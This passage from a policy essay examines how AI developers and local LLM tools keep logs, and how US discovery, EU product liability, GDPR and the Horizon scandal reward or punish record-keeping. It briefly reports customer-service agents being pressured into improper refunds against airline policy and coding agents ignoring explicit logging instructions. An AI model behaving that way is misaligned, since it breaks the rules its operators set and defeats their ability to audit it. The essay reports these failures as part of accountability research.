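LM Studio saves each chat in a structured file with times, settings and the model's name. Ollama's history file contains only what the user typed and omits prompts from other programs. Its server log may contain the full text of both sides of the chat, but only if the user has turned on detailed logging. The llama.cpp prompts survived in the operating system's command history. When Murtuza used the program interactively, however, the disk held no prompts, and an investigator would have had to copy the computer's memory while the program was running to recover them.

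These differences seem to come from what users find convenient. People who use a chat application want to return to old conversations, so LM Studio saves them. llama.cpp is a minimal engine that usually runs underneath other software, so its developers have less reason to make it save anything. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely explanation, because the records sit on the user's disk and not with the developer.

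Even LM Studio's chat history may not match what the model received, because the program fits each prompt into a template before passing it on. The final prompt appears only in a live stream, which is lost unless the user has chosen to save it. LM Studio also keeps some things its users might not expect, including requests from other programs and text extracted from uploaded documents. That text can remain after the user deletes the original document.

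The user, who may also be the suspect, controls all of this. Murtuza notes that someone who knows how the programs work could delete the chat files, discard Ollama's log or choose llama.cpp. He recommends that developers offer businesses an optional tamper-evident log with reliable timestamps. An optional log is less useful against a dishonest user, but many people choose these programs because they are private. The experiment covered one version of each program, from August 2025, so later versions may leave different traces.

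### How much developers store

Anthropic and OpenAI keep and use records on a very large scale, which is strong evidence against a simple claim of underinvestment for hosted models. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic has published findings from one million consumer conversations. OpenAI has identified repeat offenders, which required linking flagged requests to accounts over time, and its stored conversations have become evidence in litigation.

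Testing also produces many transcripts, and it shows why developers benefit from having them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the airline's policy. The usual result is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts.

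Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some had the wrong answer marked as correct, and others gave the simulated customer unclear instructions. Removing those tasks raised the models' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but the logs showed that customers who pushed for an improper refund or upgrade succeeded about four times as often with GPT-4 Turbo. A company choosing a customer-service agent would want to know about that difference.

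Despite these benefits, careful reading of logs is not yet standard practice in testing. Kirgis and colleagues blame the time and money it takes, and "too little accountability for skipping it", though this is their judgement rather than a survey finding. Storing a transcript may cost far less than having someone read it. A developer can therefore hold millions of logs and still know little about how its system fails, and a rule that only required storage would not change that.

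Outsiders can sometimes read real logs too. The public rankings for several coding tests, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to include agents' logs along with their scores. *AgentLogs* (2026) presents a much larger collection, drawn from public activity on GitHub's service for running coding agents. An earlier dataset, SWE-chat, covered 707 software projects whose developers had installed a logging tool and published the results. AgentLogs covers roughly 35,000 projects, about 50 times as many, and did not require developers to opt in. This matters because people may be less willing to publish their failures. But logs can be collected this way only when the work is already public, which excludes private exchanges such as conversations with a bank's assistant.

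For private conversations, the developer decides what to release. Anthropic has shared results from its usage data with outside partners through what it calls Anthropic Insights. Its staff first reviewed the results for quality, privacy and safety. They shared most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users had bypassed safeguards, and they gave a brief reason for anything they withheld. That seems reasonable for research into how people use Claude, but it would be less reassuring in a dispute over harm, because the company redacting the results might also be the defendant.

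Kirgis and colleagues expect many developers to resist releasing even test logs. Developers would likely object that logs would expose trade secrets or private information, or that future models would learn the test answers. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access, which would meet most of these objections without making the logs public.

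### Whether the records were good enough

The best evidence on whether logs are complete would come from engineers who have tried to use them to investigate a failure. Industry surveys usually measure something vaguer. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Deloitte, which sells advice on governance, in which only 21% of companies reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents. That figure doesn't show how many companies could reconstruct an incident from their logs, since a company can have a mature governance model without good logs, and vice versa.

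Companies rarely publish incident reports that discuss the quality of their own records. One exception is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. It describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

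Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the report's explanation of why the investigation was difficult. Anthropic's tests had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy and security controls also restricted when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine the interactions needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

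This is one company's account of a quality problem that involved no injury or lawsuit. But the explanation is fairly credible, because the delay harmed Anthropic itself. The case also shows that access to records matters, as well as whether they exist. Rules about who could open the conversations caused the delay, and a larger archive under the same rules would not have helped.

Evidence about what logs contain comes mostly from research software. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and compared 16 methods of producing them. Most methods record inputs, results and operational details such as timing or cost. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions, and fewer still reliably track a task when one agent hands it to another. This is partly because software can copy a prompt or a tool's response as it passes through, but someone has to design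 a way to link each action to the permission that governed it.

Logs that don't record permissions could not show whether anyone had authorised the advisory firm's transaction. Commercial systems may do better or worse than these 16 methods, since published prototypes tend to demonstrate one new feature and leave out things a product would need.

Older machine learning practice shows a similar pattern. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) summarises a study of 110 open-source applications by Foalem and colleagues. They found the most logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, in the part that trains the model, and the fewest in the part that deploys it. This is only weak evidence of poor logging after release, because a single statement can run millions of times and record an entire conversation. Still, it suggests that the programmers thought more about whether training worked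 than about explaining the system's later behaviour.

AI agents now make some of these choices when they write software. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) compares 4,550 sets of code changes proposed by agents with 3,276 proposed by people, across 81 established projects. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the projects, but where both added logging, agents added 30% more per thousand lines of code. More worryingly, agents failed to follow explicit requests about logging 67% of the time, however specific the request was. Newer agents may well follow instructions better, but for now a manager who asks for a log should check that the code produces one.

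### How long records last and whether anyone could alter them

Public documents on retention mostly describe policies. One of Wan and colleagues' indicators covers whether a company discloses how it keeps and deletes data. OpenAI earned the point, but Anthropic did not, because its policy left unclear how a user's deletion request would affect data used to train present and future models. Neither result shows how long ordinary logs are kept. Privacy policies also typically set the maximum time a company will keep someone's data, whereas an investigator needs to know the minimum.

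There is even less evidence on tampering. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes working software that collects events from a model's fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring in one tamper-evident record. The paper reports that developers can add the software to existing systems with modest effort. It leaves for future research how developers and auditors use such records in practice, and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour.

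If protection against tampering really adds so little overhead, that overhead is a poor reason to go without it. The more likely obstacle is that the protection does little for the engineers who run the system, so even a small overhead may be enough for them to put it off.

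## How lawsuits punish and reward record-keeping

A company that deletes its logs after 30 days usually breaks no law. But once somebody sues or seems likely to, the company must keep anything that might be relevant evidence. During discovery, a stage of civil lawsuits in the United States, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, even if it hurts the side that hands it over. Spoliation means destroying or failing to preserve evidence that a party had a duty to keep.

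### What a US judge can do about a missing log

Discovery covers material that a party possesses or controls. A client who sued over the advice assistant could demand the conversations the developer had stored, but not ones it had never stored. Judges also weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it, so a company with a badly organised archive can more easily justify not searching it.

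The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company knows that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. The company must then suspend its routine deletion, which is called a litigation hold. A company that is slow to notice harm can therefore go on deleting records for longer. Suppose the advisory firm keeps logs for 30 days, the steering starts on March 1, and the first client threatens to sue on April 15. The firm must save everything from March 16 onward, but it has already lawfully deleted the first two weeks. If its staff had spotted the pattern on March 20, the duty would probably have begun then, and the firm would have had to keep the whole record.

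Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) deals with lost electronic records. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
2. The information is lost.
3. The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
4. Further discovery cannot restore or replace it.

A judge who finds that the loss hurt the other side may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as barring the company from relying on whatever is left of the data. The judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the company, or tell a jury that it may or must presume this, only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and gross carelessness is not enough. The New York Times and other publishers, in a motion against OpenAI (News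 Plaintiffs, 2026), cite a 2025 appeals ruling that intent only has to be more likely than not.

Before 2015, some federal courts allowed the unfavourable inference even when a party had lost the data through negligence alone. The committee that rewrote the rule believed that fear of such penalties had led companies to spend too much on saving data, so the current rule, which governs AI logs, was partly meant to get companies to keep less.

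In the earlier model, the developer would keep a record only if the penalty for a missing one exceeded $25 million per incident. Under Rule 37(e), a developer faces no penalty if it never made the log or if it deleted the log before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

### A crash record that Tesla could not find

On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla driver using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, looked away from the road to pick up his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

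Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The plaintiffs then spent years trying to get the snapshot from Tesla, which said it did not have it.

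In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to check its data. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the computer can trigger software updates that endanger stored data. He worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

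Tesla later said in court that the snapshot had been on its own servers all along. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said it had not hidden anything. But a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database.

The plaintiffs' lawyers believe Tesla acted deliberately, but the judge, Beth Bloom, did not find "sufficient evidence" of intent. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data. Rule 37(e) would hardly have supported a harsher sanction, because the data had been recovered and nobody had proved intent.

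In August 2025 the jury returned a verdict of about $243 million against Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the jurors held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensatory damages and another $200 million in punitive damages.

Some of that $200 million may have been punishment for the missing data. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". But the jurors had also heard about earlier crashes and Tesla's habit of overstating what Autopilot could do, so nobody can say how much of the award was for the missing data.

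The snapshot was useful to both sides. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had still planned a path through the place where the couple were standing. At just over 60 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in a little under two seconds and a little over one second. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have warned the driver that the road was ending. Smith argued that the driver had plenty of time to react if he had been watching, and the jurors assigned the driver two-thirds of the blame. In terms of the earlier model, the same record increased both Tesla's exposure and its savings in legal defence. If the snapshot was as helpful to Tesla as Smith told the jury, the company went without good evidence for five years.

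In February 2026 the trial court refused to set the verdict aside, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court, where the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the court to overturn the award or to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would bring the punitive damages below $130 million. The appeal was still pending then.

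Tesla has settled several other suits since the verdict. One, reported by IT之家 in September 2026, concerned a fatal Autopilot crash in California, and its terms are confidential. A settlement keeps damaging records from a jury, and usually from everyone else. The records in *Benavides* reached a jury because the plaintiffs turned down what they called "a lot of money", the police had stored the computers for five years, and a hacker could still read them. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

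### Millions of ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train ChatGPT and that ChatGPT repeats them to users. Stored conversations could show how often it does so. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable "30-day tables" and then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. This practice is similar to that of the developer in the earlier model, except that OpenAI had been on notice of a lawsuit since the newspaper filed it.

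The publishers asked for a preservation order in January 2025. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case for District Judge Sidney Stein, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Her follow-up order of May 16, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), records that OpenAI asked her within two days to reconsider. She refused, and Stein left her order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that one could infer that some users would delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright. An order that Wang signed in October ended the duty to save new conversations as of September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

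The parties also fought over how much the publishers could see. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and initially settled for the 20 million that OpenAI proposed. OpenAI then tried to hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works (The National Law Review, 2026). Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) objected on privacy grounds, but Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026.

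By then OpenAI had delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang told the company it had made the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang found that OpenAI's designated witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that his answers and the lawyers' objections had obstructed the questioning (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). She also ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations that predate its filter against repeating protected text, but postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

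The publishers filed a new motion for sanctions on July 9, 2026, after questioning the witness again. Its central claims are allegations, and OpenAI disputes them. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI:

- deleted billions of consumer conversations and nearly all its API logs after the first suit, and continued deleting consumer conversations after the May 2025 order
- compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable
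- told the court that it had no practical way to search its logs for the publishers' articles, although it had already collected 78 million conversations, removed identifying details and built tools to search them
- let more than a million conversations chosen for the 20 million sample disappear, and replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error.

According to the motion, missing and replaced conversations make up 10% of the sample, though its figures add up to closer to 9%. The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat it as established that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, instruct the jury accordingly, and make OpenAI pay their costs.

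AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called the allegations "blatantly false". OpenAI formally replied on August 14 that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Whitford's *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker* (2026) reports that Microsoft, also a defendant, opposed the motion too and fears "significant spillover prejudice".

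The court seems not to have ruled on the motion by early December. A month earlier, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers were also still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can settle issues without a trial.

The harshest penalties for lost data depend on intent, which the publishers infer from the gap between what OpenAI told the court and what it could do. But OpenAI may have been right that it could not search its whole archive, because searching tens of billions of compressed conversations is much harder than searching 78 million prepared ones. Even so, the statement would have been misleading if OpenAI knew that the court was settling for a sample because of it.

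Any deletions after May 13, 2025 would be harder to defend, because an explicit order was in force. In February 2026, Wang referred to an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had obeyed it. The publishers argue that disobeying an order falls under a separate part of the rule, 37(b), which lets a judge treat disputed facts as proved even if the company was only careless. If Wang agrees, deleting data will be much riskier under a preservation order than under the general duty to preserve. Such an order still covers only what a company has or will generate in the ordinary course of business, and it comes after somebody has sued.

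Unfortunately, the dispute could discourage other developers from keeping records. OpenAI appears to have assembled its 78 million conversations to study how often ChatGPT repeats protected text, which is useful work, but once the collection existed, the publishers could demand it. OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs, and nobody can compel a company to hand over documentation it never wrote. The dispute is also expensive. The New York Times alone has spent more than $28 million on suits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity, AsiaOne reports. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), a law firm's note for companies that build or use AI, warns them of "the risk of expansive preservation demands".

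Yet OpenAI also has a use for the logs. It has publicly described the repetition of articles as a rare bug, and a fair sample of conversations would be the natural way to prove that. The first sanction the publishers want would bar OpenAI from using the sample but let the publishers use it for limited purposes. Losing the right to use such records could be a real penalty for a developer when they are mostly favourable.

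### When the logs become public

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. Altman later apologised for the company's failure to alert the police to the banned account.

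On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the case's chat logs sealed, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley found that the defendants had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, particularly since the press had already published much of the material. She set release for December 8, with narrow redactions and an exception for conversations about weapons and explosives. The decision is about public access and does not order OpenAI to give the plaintiffs anything or decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

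OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown the act applies to ChatGPT. Another court could decide differently after hearing fuller arguments, but for now a developer cannot rely on the act to keep conversations out of public view.

A developer therefore risks bad publicity as well as damages. These records also bear on what OpenAI knew. A company that never reviewed its users' conversations would have had no banned account to explain, but as with the negligence rules compared earlier, that would protect it only if a court judged it by what it actually knew.

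### The EU's presumption of defectiveness

Most courts in continental Europe have nothing like US discovery, so an injured person may never see the developer's records. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives claimants more access, but only for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A model released earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

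The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defect. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A patient whom an AI system had told to take a dangerous dose could claim under it, but the clients of the advice assistant could not, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

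Suppose such a patient sues the developer. The case would go roughly like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At the patient's request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets.
3. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This is the presumption of defectiveness.
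4. The developer may try to rebut the presumption. The patient still has to prove the injury and its link to the defect, although the court presumes the link too if the injury is typical of that kind of defect.

The court can also require the developer to present technical evidence in an easily understandable form. According to one of the directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law), this duty can extend to new documents that the developer compiles from evidence it already has. For example, a developer could have to write a guide to its log fields.

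If a developer never made a log, it has no log at its disposal and nothing to compile from it, so it can comply with the order by handing over nothing. The same seems to be true if it deleted the log before the patient sued. The directive leaves duties to preserve evidence to national law, which varies.

Another part of the directive does cover records that a developer never made. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement designed to protect against the harm that occurred. A recital specifically includes products that lack the means to log information about their operation when EU or national law requires it, which answers the objection that logs only record an accident and do not protect anyone. If the maker of the dosing system fails to build in logging that the law requires, the patient should get the presumption without having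 to show what the log would have contained. The text covers "the means to log", so a developer that built the logging function but let the logs expire too soon would have a better argument against the presumption.

A court may also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, "in particular" because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must still show that the defect or link is at least likely. One recital gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A court could presumably treat missing logs as one reason for the difficulty. If so, a developer that kept clear logs would have a better chance of avoiding the presumption. No court has yet interpreted these rules, and 27 countries will apply them through their own laws.

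Claimants have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Their claims generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. A developer that deletes conversations after a month will rarely have the relevant one when it needs to rebut a presumption.

### A proposal with a stronger reward for records

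In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that someone was at fault in building or using an AI system. Unlike the product rules, it could have covered financial losses wherever national law did. Its disclosure rules would have applied only to high-risk systems, meaning those with the sensitive uses listed in the EU AI Act. These uses include credit scoring but not ordinary investment advice, so the advisory firm's clients probably couldn't have relied on the disclosure rules either.

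For systems within its scope, the proposal went further than the Product Liability Directive. A potential claimant could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence before suing, if the company had already refused a direct request. A court could also have ordered a company to preserve evidence. If the company disobeyed either order, the court would have presumed it had breached its duty of care.

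The proposal would also have rewarded record-keeping. Courts would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. For a high-risk system, the company could have escaped that presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. Good logs would have been the obvious way to show this. According to the explanatory text, this exception could encourage companies to meet their documentation and recording duties.

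A company with no log could still have answered a disclosure order by truthfully saying so, but it would then have had much more trouble using the exception. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so courts never tested the idea.

### When courts assume that the computer works

All these rules concern people who claim that a computer system harmed them. Sometimes the system's owner is the accuser and uses the system's records as evidence. English courts then presume that the computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

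The law used to be stricter in criminal cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. This test was not always demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were reliable. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that the section served no useful purpose and was hard to apply to large networks. Parliament abolished it, and the change took effect in 2000.

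At the time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system developed by Fujitsu, in branches across the country. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the people who ran the branch responsible. Over the next 15 years or so, it and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people, often with no evidence of a loss except Horizon's figures.

Contrary evidence can rebut the presumption, but the branch managers had little means of getting any. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon. In a civil case brought by 555 claimants, the Post Office resisted disclosing the log and its lawyers dismissed it as a red herring, but it turned out to be central. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times.

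His judgment also describes how little Fujitsu recorded about those of its staff who could alter branch data remotely. Fujitsu began logging these privileged users only in 2009, and until 2015 the logs showed when they logged on and off but not what they did in between. Even if Fujitsu had disclosed those logs in full, a branch manager could not have used them to prove that Fujitsu had changed the accounts, because they would have looked the same whether or not anyone had altered the data.

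The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. The Post Office could request detailed audit data from Fujitsu, but in many cases it had not. The judgment also quotes 2013 advice from Simon Clarke, a lawyer working for the Post Office. Clarke had heard that someone had given an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems, and that staff had been advised that they would not have to disclose anything they did not minute. He told the Post Office that it had a legal duty to record and retain such material. Although second-hand, his account is unusually direct evidence that people inside an organisation may see a disclosure rule as a reason not to write things down.

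Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024, and in January 2025 the government called for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption was not the only cause of the Horizon scandal, since a prosecutor who disclosed the error log would have given defendants a way to challenge the presumption. But the rule makes error logs unattractive to a company that relies on its own system's records as evidence, because courts presume the records are reliable without the logs, and the logs can only cast doubt on them. The same would be true if the advisory firm sued a client over a trade and offered its assistant's record as proof that the client had approved it.

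### Which rules reward an empty archive

The table shows what each rule means for a company that made a record and kept it, and for one that never made it.

| Rule | If the company kept the record | If it never made the record |
|---|---|---|
| US discovery and Rule 37(e) | The opponent can demand it, and the company can use it in its defence | No penalty |
| EU Product Liability Directive, disclosure | A court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible | No presumption from this rule |
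| EU Product Liability Directive, mandatory safety requirements | The company can use it to rebut a presumption | Presumption of defectiveness, if the law required the means to log |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive, high-risk systems | It could have helped to defeat a presumption of causation | The company would have found that presumption harder to escape |
| English presumption for computers | An error log can help the company's opponent | The company's figures still count as reliable |
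| The abolished section 69, for prosecutors | It could help to prove that the computer worked | Other evidence had to prove it, though a witness could be enough |

US discovery and the English presumption most clearly favour a company that never made records that would have hurt its case. The disclosure rule in the Product Liability Directive has the same weakness when it operates alone. In US cases, the company loses this advantage if it needs to prove something itself, such as that its policy checks ran, because a jury may not believe it without records.

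Under Rule 37(e), a company avoids a penalty if it never logs or if it deletes its logs before anyone could foresee a lawsuit. Most companies should choose short retention, because it keeps most of the everyday benefit of logging. Deleting logs after the duty to preserve evidence begins is the riskiest choice, because it can turn a defensible gap in the records into evidence of bad faith. US law therefore gives companies a good reason to delete logs early and on a fixed schedule.

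A legal logging requirement changes this only if a court attaches a consequence to breaking it. US law links the breach to a consequence only loosely. The committee that rewrote Rule 37(e) noted that a separate legal duty to keep information does not necessarily create a duty to preserve it for a lawsuit. The EU's presumption is more direct, because the breach itself shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

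Even this presumption may be too weak when claims are small. It costs a developer roughly the damages at stake multiplied by the increase in its chance of losing. If that chance rose from 20% to 80%, the claims from one incident would have to exceed about $42 million before the presumption cost more than the $25 million threshold in the earlier model. A European court would rarely award that much for one patient's injury. Claims over a defect that injured hundreds of people might reach that total if enough of them sued.

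## Privacy, storage and security as reasons to delete

Deleting logs early has legal advantages, but developers may have other reasons for doing it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an archive of those conversations can leak. Storing the archive also costs money, and European law limits how long a company may keep it. These are legitimate reasons to keep less, but they justify deleting some kinds of records much better than others.

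### What the GDPR lets a company keep

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any log that someone could link to a person. Under its data minimisation rule, a company may process only personal data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the company's purpose. Under its storage limitation rule, the company may keep the data in a form that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires.

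The company has to state a purpose for keeping logs, and that purpose determines the period, since neither principle specifies a number of days. Catching abuse might justify a month, and defending against claims that can arrive years later might justify longer, but a vague hope that the logs will prove useful probably doesn't justify keeping them at all. The penalties favour deletion, because a company that breaks these principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while the GDPR sets no general minimum period for keeping logs.

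A legal duty to log weakens the privacy case for deletion. Complying with a legal obligation is a lawful ground for processing personal data, and people cannot insist on erasure of data that a company is legally required to keep. Where the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems applies, a developer can't cite storage limitation as a reason to delete them after 30 days. But the duty justifies only what the law requires, so a company that must keep a record of events needs a separate justification for saving every word of every conversation. A vaguely worded duty therefore gives little protection to a developer that logs extensively.

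The obligation must also come from EU or national law. A company under a US court order needs another ground, such as its legitimate interest in defending a lawsuit, and has to weigh that against its users' interests.

### OpenAI's objection and the court's answer

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to save the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI (2025) objected in a June 3 filing that the order was making it break its promises. It told the court that it purged chats within 30 days after users deleted them or closed a "Temporary Chat". It also kept API logs for only 30 days, and offered some businesses no retention at all. It called its commitments to API customers "ironclad", although its published policy made an exception for data it was legally required to keep.

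In a letter sent the day after the order, OpenAI had said that compliance was "not a switch-flip" and needed significant engineering work, infrastructure changes and computing resources. The June filing estimated that complying with the order as written would take months of engineering time and a sum of money redacted from the public version. Yet within two weeks of the order, OpenAI was saving text prompts and replies from both ChatGPT and the API, which was evidently much easier than complying with the whole order. Wang then limited the order to what the company had managed to do, so OpenAI never had to do most of the estimated work.

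OpenAI had a better argument about relevance. It already held tens of billions of conversations, and said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the additional ones would be irrelevant to their claims. In a later filing about the sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% were potentially relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. That is a lot of private material to keep for a little evidence, but almost any log kept for investigations has the same problem, because harmful events are rare and nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter.

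OpenAI also pointed out that API customers cannot delete individual logs, so Judge Wang's worry about people deleting chats to hide infringement did not apply to them. The argument seems right, but Wang kept the order in force for API logs.

Wang's main question was whether the law prevented OpenAI from saving the data or OpenAI just preferred not to. In January 2025 she refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited "numerous privacy laws and regulations". In May, Wang observed in *Order* (2025) that the company still had not said whether it would take such steps without a court order, and she required it to save the data even if privacy laws called for deletion. Three days later, she considered her question answered because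 OpenAI was taking steps to comply. She left open whether saving everything was proportionate.

Privacy worked better as an argument for limiting the order's scope and who could see the data. The agreement that ended the duty to save new chats also excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), only a small, audited legal and security team can open the remaining chats, which date from April to September 2025. The National Law Review reports that when Judge Stein upheld the release of the 20 million conversations, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests. He found that the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected those interests adequately.

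### What the published terms promise

OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar retention terms for ordinary users and businesses. The table draws on OpenAI's statement about the lawsuit, OpenAI's current API documentation, and three Anthropic pages: *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Type of data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
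| Consumer chats | Available until the user deletes them, then purged within 30 days | The same |
| Consumer chats flagged for misuse | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the classifier's scores |
| Ordinary API logs | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Zero data retention | Approved customers | Approved customers on older models; only a temporary option for some on newer ones |

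The companies largely chose the 30-day period themselves. For chats that a user deletes, it roughly matches the GDPR's one-month deadline for responding to an erasure request, but the GDPR has no 30-day rule for API logs. Both companies keep data longer when it is useful. If a user agrees, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years for training. OpenAI keeps files that customers upload through its API, and the stored state of some agents, until the customer deletes them.

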